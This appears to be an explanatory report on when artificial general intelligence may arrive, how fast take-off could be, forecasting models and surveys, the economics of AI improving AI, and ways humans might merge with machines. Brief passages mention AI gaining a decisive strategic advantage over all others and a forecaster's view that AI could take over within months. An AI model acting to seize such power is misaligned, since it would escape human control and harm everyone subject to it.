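# Will artificial general intelligence arrive suddenly, and how soon could humans merge with machines?

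## What do general intelligence, take-off and merging mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks, and take-off is the period between AGI and superintelligence. Merging means joining a human mind and a machine so closely that they think or act as one system. The date of AGI and the length of the take-off determine how long people have to build merging technology before machines are so capable that a brain could add nothing to them. They also affect how soon that technology could exist, because very capable AI could do much of the neuroscience and engineering needed to build it.

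### Where the ideas came from

The argument for a sudden transition is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each system building a better designer than itself. The argument doesn't establish how long each round takes, and people wouldn't call the result an explosion if each round took ten years. Today "intelligence explosion" means a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI doing AI research, that compresses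 years of advances into months or less.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea as the "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He listed very close links between people and computers as one route to greater-than-human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then combined machine intelligence and merging in a single prediction that computers would reach the human level and people would merge with them some years later.

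In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how fast AI would take off. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected something between a few hours and a few years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Hanson also thought that the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains, in which case AGI and the most radical form of merging would arrive together. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, so AGI and merging now need separate forecasts.

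### What counts as AGI

Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in an article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. Around 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it as the title for a book about machines with general abilities, as the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu recounts in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

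Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never had a settled definition. OpenAI's founding charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Some surveys of researchers define it as the full automation of every occupation, while others refer to every task, or to most professions at the level of a typical worker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares eight such definitions. One of them expresses AGI as a percentage score across ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

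The definition of general intelligence can change a forecaster's date even when her expectations stay the same. Suppose she expects software that matches the best experts at all desk work in 2032, and robots that can do a plumber's or a nurse's job in 2045. Her date is 2032 if general intelligence means handling all cognitive tasks, and 2045 if it means handling all occupations. If it means doing "most economically valuable work", her date depends on how much of the economy she counts as physical.

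Real answers differ far more than hers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" was 2047, while the median for every occupation "becoming fully automatable" was 2116. That 69-year gap is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably fill every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, because full automation needs economic adoption as well as ability. But "automatable" refers to ability. The phrasing probably explains much of the gap, since the same researchers report that framing can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed.

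Adoption should be dated separately, however. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

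The vagueness of the term "AGI" caused public confusion in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra's results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 were not clear either, because they depended on the software around the model. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an AI must figure out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

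Whether a system counts as general also depends on how reliable it must be. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 could handle alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent. Someone could call that system general at the 50 percent rate and deny it at 80 percent. It falls short of the definition at the start of this section, since top experts do not become unreliable after an hour or so of work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

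### The milestones in order

Because "AGI" is so elastic, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, breaks the road into narrower steps. Four of them matter here, in the order in which the group expects them:

1. **Automated Coder.** A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI.
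3. **AGI.** AI equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. **Superintelligence.** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder in research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A company whose AI writes all its code can run experiments faster, but people still decide which ones are worth running. Once AI also has research taste, the loop that Good described can run without human researchers. This can happen before AGI, because a system might be superb at AI research but mediocre at law or reading X-rays.

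The AI Futures Project counts a system as AGI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare in the present day, it could fully automate 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do all of them at once. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and its mid-2026 update uses "AGI" for the same thing. The test leaves out hands-on jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so AGI in this sense could arrive while people still have plenty of that work to do.

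"Much better than the best humans" also has a numerical version. The lead of a superintelligence over the best human must be twice the lead of the best human over the median professional. If *s* is skill in standard deviations, then

$$s_{\text{superintelligence}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, superintelligence begins at nine. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion would reach that level. No one can measure ability as precisely as the formula implies, and the group admits that its step from research skill to general ability is very rough. The formula still shows how far apart AGI and superintelligence are.

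### How fast is fast?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead defined take-off speed by economic growth. He calls a take-off slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four-year stretch containing the one-year doubling would also show a doubling, and the condition would hold trivially. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent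 annual growth, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Christiano's slow take-off would therefore still be the fastest boom in history, but several years of abnormal growth would give warning before output doubled in a single year.

Economic history suggests there would be a warning of this sort. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found cases only before 3000 BC, when estimates of output are little more than educated guesses.

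Yet an economic measure can miss what is happening inside the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose everything else stays at 100 units while the AI part grows smoothly, tenfold every year. When the AI part reaches 12.5 units, total output is 112.5. A year later the AI part is 125 and the total is 225, so the world economy has doubled in a year. Over the four years before that, it had grown by only an eighth. This is a fast take-off on Christiano's measure, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Tenfold annual growth is plausible for a single company. The AI Futures Project says that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, grew at that rate for several years, though the project expects a slowdown soon.

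Other authors measure take-off from a different starting point. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander had been calling this kind of scenario "slow", but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. If take-off is measured only from AGI, it lasts a year or less.

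In this report, a take-off from AGI to superintelligence is fast if it takes about a year or less and slow if it takes five years or more. For take-offs in between, we give the number of years.

### Speed, jumps and leads

People who expect a "rapid and decisive" transition often have several separate claims in mind, and speed is only one of them. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats speed separately from continuity. Alexander illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous, since each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but still too steep to ski down safely.

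A discontinuity is a jump, where nothing nearly as good existed shortly before. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse version to give warning. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would already transform the world. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper, but when it grows at the same rate from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

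A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or system to overpower all others. A fast take-off makes such a lead more likely, because the same delay in months amounts to more progress. At an ordinary pace, a rival six months behind the leader is half a year's progress behind. If the leader makes five years of progress in those six months, the rival is five years behind, even if it hasn't slowed down. Ord gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest when AI improves AI. But several companies could go through a fast take-off together without any of them gaining a decisive lead, and one government could gain such a lead over a slow decade by controlling the supply of chips.

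### The forms merging could take

Most people who work with AI today use a screen, a keyboard or speech, so they exchange information with it through their eyes, ears, fingers and voice. A person and a good assistant can already accomplish things together that neither could alone, but this collaboration falls short of merging as defined above. Surgery to merge with a machine would be worthwhile only if it provided more than this collaboration already does.

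A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. To read signals, it uses sensors on the scalp or electrodes in or on the brain to pick up electrical activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movement or word. To write signals, it stimulates nerve cells. A BCI that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is very valuable to that person, but it does roughly what a mouse does, so it gives no advantage to someone with working hands. To merge a person with an AI, a BCI would have to carry thoughts in progress in both directions, quickly enough for the AI's contribution to become part of the person's own reasoning.

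Gradual replacement would go further, with surgeons or tiny machines swapping pieces of the brain, a little at a time, for artificial parts that do the same job, while the person stays awake and recognisably the same. Philosophers have long used this as a thought experiment about identity. It would be extremely hard to engineer, because each part must respond to its neighbours just as the tissue it replaces did, and nobody yet knows how much of that tissue's detail matters. At the end there may be no biological brain left, and the artificial one could in principle connect to other machines far more easily.

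Whole brain emulation aims for a similar result by copying a brain. Scientists would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, model how its cells behave, and run the model on a computer accurately enough to reproduce that brain's thinking. The emulation could then run faster than a living brain, or in many copies. But the scan might kill the original person, or leave them alive, unchanged and not merged with anything. Whether emulation counts as merging with machines or as leaving a successor among them is a philosophical dispute that better scanners won't settle.

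The merging lag is the time between AGI and the first merging technology that healthy people can use to think with AI. An implant that restores speech after a stroke doesn't end the lag, and neither does a headset that only detects drowsiness. If the take-off lasts one year and the merging lag lasts ten, humans will first merge with machines nine years after superintelligence arrives.

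## When do forecasters expect artificial general intelligence?

Forecasts made in 2026 for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The later dates come mainly from large panels of experts, and the earlier ones from people who build AI or model its progress for a living. Several people in the second group moved their dates closer in November, having seen evidence that emerged after the panels answered.

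### Panels, surveys and markets

The most carefully specified recent question appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well in tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this if it happened at all. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of its useful non-physical tasks.

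The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. These years are earlier than the panel's overall forecast because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by about 2057.

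The 2050 forecast looks odd beside the panel's other answers. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts therefore expected about twenty years to pass between that milestone and AI that does everyone's office work. They also expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete at that success rate would be only 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

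The largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their median forecasts were 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Assuming science continues without disruption, they gave a 10 percent chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037. A year earlier, 738 researchers had given medians of 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and apparently brought the forecasts forward by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.

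Turning thousands of such answers into one date takes some judgement. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The method of combining them can matter a great deal when people disagree. Suppose half of a group is sure that AGI will come in 2035 and the other half is sure of 2095. The average probability is 50 percent in every year between, so one person changing sides can move the group's median by sixty years. Real answers are less polarised, but a single median can still hide a split between two groups of respondents.

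Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, expect general AI sooner than either group of experts. In mid-2026 the median forecast of about 1,900 users for the "first general AI system" was November 2030, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a complicated model car with robot hands. The median forecast for "weakly general" AI, which has to meet a lower standard, was September 2027. It must pass a simpler Turing test and a test of common sense, score well in school mathematics, and succeed at the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

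Users also estimated that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Added to September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. The main reason for this mismatch is probably the model car, since a system could be superintelligent at every cognitive task and still lack the hands to build one. Different people also answered the two questions, and adding medians doesn't give an exact result.

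Unlike the panels, Metaculus users have not moved their forecasts earlier. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) went from April 2030 in early 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026. The range has narrowed, though, as users now give less weight both to AGI in the next year or so and to AGI in the late 2030s.

### The people building it

Heads of AI companies have tended to name early dates and have seldom given probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher than to AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away.

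Some of their researchers share this optimism. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, wrote in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that some company researchers they respect expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the three of them did. These researchers made the same prediction in private as in public, though many others expected it to take longer. People inside the companies see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but people who expect AI to change the world soon are also more likely to take a job at an AI company.

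### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project gets its dates by simulating a leading AI company and then adjusting the results by judgement. In the simulation, researchers, AI systems and chips together increase "effective compute". This measure combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in software, which are counted as the extra computing power that older methods would need to produce the same ability. As effective compute grows, the company's AI gets better at coding and research taste, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. The team runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a probability distribution of outcomes.

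To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, the team must estimate how much effective compute it would require. In December 2025 the team relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based on the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers.

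They favour the speed-up, and they offer a simple version of the calculation that anyone can check. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, then *u* − 1 is the part that AI contributes, since a speed-up of 1 means no help at all. The simple version assumes that this part doubles every *d* months:

$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026 and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19, and that takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. He estimated that each doubling takes five months, so the growth would take 21 months and the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

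All three numbers are estimates. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4. Kokotajlo chose a value between these. He based the doubling time on the same employees' reports, in which the average rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a twelvefold rise in *u* − 1, or a doubling time of about two months. He lengthened it to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far above its trend, and then to five because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. The figure of 20 is rounded down from the full model's 32. A company can also use AI wastefully, giving many copies a task that one good programmer could do, so it might replace its programmers before the speed-up reaches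 32.

Raising the last of these numbers, the threshold, from 20 to 32 delays the Automated Coder by less than four months, to September 2028. Today's speed-up matters much more. If it is 1.2, the date moves to May 2029, and if it is 4, as Anthropic's employees estimate, the date moves to September 2027. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers now would therefore improve this forecast more than arguments about how good an Automated Coder must be.

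The full model usually gives somewhat earlier dates, because *u* − 1 doubles faster as AI takes over more of the coding and as research speeds up. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027. His co-authors gave later medians, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

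Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, revenue and programmer speed-up all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three by judgement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed what it already believed.

### The fight over the earlier model

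The project had become famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the timelines model that accompanied the scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

titotal's main target was an assumption about time horizons. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes *T* months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

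$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.81\,T + \dots = 10\,T$$

With a first doubling of four and a half months, AI could handle tasks of unlimited length in 45 months, however short the tasks it can handle now. As titotal pointed out, the forecast therefore depends almost not at all on what AI can do today. Suppose an AI needs 15 doublings to become a superhuman coder. If the tasks it could handle now were about 32,000 times shorter, it would need 30 doublings, but the extra 15 would add only seven months. At a constant four and a half months each, those 15 would add more than five years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past measurements badly and that the team had given little reason for choosing it.

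Lifland replied for the project. He thanked titotal, acknowledged several of the errors and corrected the model. But he defended the idea of an accelerating trend, as the AI Futures Project still does, on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point rise to infinity. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us when the steep rise begins, and a formula that reaches infinity in under four years assumes much of the answer. They disagreed more deeply about whether a rough model is better than none. titotal thought people were basing life decisions on numbers too unreliable to justify them, while Lifland thought an explicit model that others could criticise was better than unaided intuition.

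The new December 2025 model moved the project's dates for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of the change came from better modelling, particularly of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and much less from new evidence about AI. So titotal was right that the earlier dates depended heavily on modelling choices.

### A year of revisions

Then, in April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He now thought an Automated Coder would need to handle one-year tasks at 80 percent success, rather than three-year tasks as he had previously said.

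| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The last row is the most dramatic because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member of the team now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Depending on the forecaster, they gave AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody, including governments and companies, deliberately slows AI down by much.

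METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic changed their minds. The team inferred from it that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

The team then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives the end of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the full model and taking the median of only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. When the team also required a smaller speed-up in May, which seems to have happened, the date moved later.

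This filtering is hard to trust. If a model gives an event less than a 4 percent chance and the event happens, it may have been a fluke, or the model may be wrong. The surviving histories are the model's most extreme ones, and if the model is wrong, there is no particular reason to trust their predictions for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions about what it was. The straight-line methods don't have this weakness, but they also assume that recent months are the start of a trend and not a temporary burst.

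Others moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could potentially take over within six to twelve months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published an influential report in 2020 with a median of 2050 for AGI. In November 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

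### Who has been right so far

*AI 2027* was specific enough for its writers to check against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised the figure to 75 percent in July, and by August the team's range was 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

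Some individual predictions were far off despite the overall figure. AI was far less prominent in opinion surveys than the scenario had predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The more serious error was overestimating how much AI would speed up software research, which drives the whole scenario. The team itself estimated in early 2026 that the speed-up had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario called for. Revenue, however, exceeded the prediction. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

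That comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which checks several groups' forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics, but AI was improving faster than almost anything they had forecast before. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September.

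Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Yet AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. This is a good reason to discount the 2047 median from the previous year's survey, which also came from AI researchers.

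Company leaders have a mixed record. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed. Todd judges the leaders less harshly because he considers how late their predictions were, rather than only whether they met the deadline. He suggests that what they expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. For anyone deciding how to prepare, the size of the error matters more than the number of missed deadlines. But Todd's rule covers near-term predictions and may not hold for AGI.

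Some much older forecasts have held up surprisingly well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount of computing the human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed his date to 2040. The method's results depend on how one estimates the brain's computing power, and luck may partly explain its two best-known successes. Expert surveys gave more stable dates but were hardly more informative. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About a decade later, after ChatGPT was released, the median for a harder milestone was 2047.

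All this suggests that the panels' dates should be earlier, but not by how much. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where progress is easy to measure and AI companies were working hard. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. If AGI requires skills that are hard to test automatically, the recent errors may be a poor guide to when it will arrive.

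### Why the dates differ

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. Both definitions exclude manual work but require AI to do nearly all other work. The panel's standard is lower in one respect, since AI need only beat a 90th-percentile professional rather than the top experts. It is higher in two others, because the system must be on sale at a reasonable price and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Those two conditions could plausibly add a few years to the panel's forecast, but hardly twenty.

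Question wording distorts forecasts more, especially in surveys that people answer quickly. Besides the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, the dates in the 2023 survey changed a great deal depending on whether researchers had to name a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability. Even careful forecasters can misreport what a question asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, first presented 23 percent as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert certain of moderate progress could still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. titotal and others pointed out the error, and the institute reworded its report.

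Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as technology allows. The panel forecast what will actually happen, including any wars, regulation or agreements to pause. Someone who thinks AGI is technically possible in 2028 but expects governments to delay it by ten years could give either group's answer, depending on whether she counts the delay.

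In the panel's early results, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast. Much of the disagreement over AGI is about how far skill at AI research carries over to other kinds of work. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AGI as one more research problem, which a company with superhuman researchers should solve quickly. The panel's forecast of twenty years between day-long programming tasks and AGI makes sense only if other professions are much harder to automate than software.

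Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, despite having published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. AI research gives quick feedback because a company can run an experiment and see whether the new model scores better. Medicine, management and law give much less feedback, and an AI may need data from those fields that cleverness inside an AI company cannot supply. METR studied only the automation of AI research. A forecaster who always expected progress to stall between automated AI research and general ability could therefore accept all of METR's numbers, bring her date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027, and leave her AGI date unchanged.

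## How could AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

The forecasts that AGI will arrive early assume that AI will do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. Any such help brings AGI closer, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to add enough research ability that the next one comes sooner, even though research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

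### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company has an AI that can do the work of its human researchers. It runs many copies, which suggest changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and keep whatever works. Some changes make the next model better at research. Others reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Either way, the company can do more research in the next round.

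That workforce could be equivalent to millions of researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size from the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a company's chips can produce. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models in one test used about half a million on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers. The AI researchers would also have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so they wouldn't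 make progress thousands of times as fast as people do.

The loop can run through hardware too, with AI designing better chips. But making new chips and building data centres takes years, whereas a company can use better software in its own research almost at once. According to Ord, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, while designing a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. He says an AI can redesign its "scaffold", the ordinary software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. Analysts therefore often hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether software alone could cause an explosion.

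Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. This feedback hasn't set off an intelligence explosion because people still did much of the work, and better chips didn't make them think any faster. As AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

Many writers call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify. According to METR's note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI progress, and others only for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind that note, uses a clearer test, calling an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers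 and chips stays the same.

### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress across a whole economy. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the computing power a company needs to reach a given level of performance, so that *A* doubles when the company needs half as much. In Jones's model, *A* rises at the speed

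$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *L* is research labour and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures duplication of effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows as *A* rises. Industries have kept up steady progress by putting ever more effort into research.

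AI changes this because better software enlarges the workforce. If a company has automated all its research, and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then the computing power used for research, *C*, multiplied by *A*. As Ord shows, putting *L* = *CA* into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1+\lambda-\beta$$

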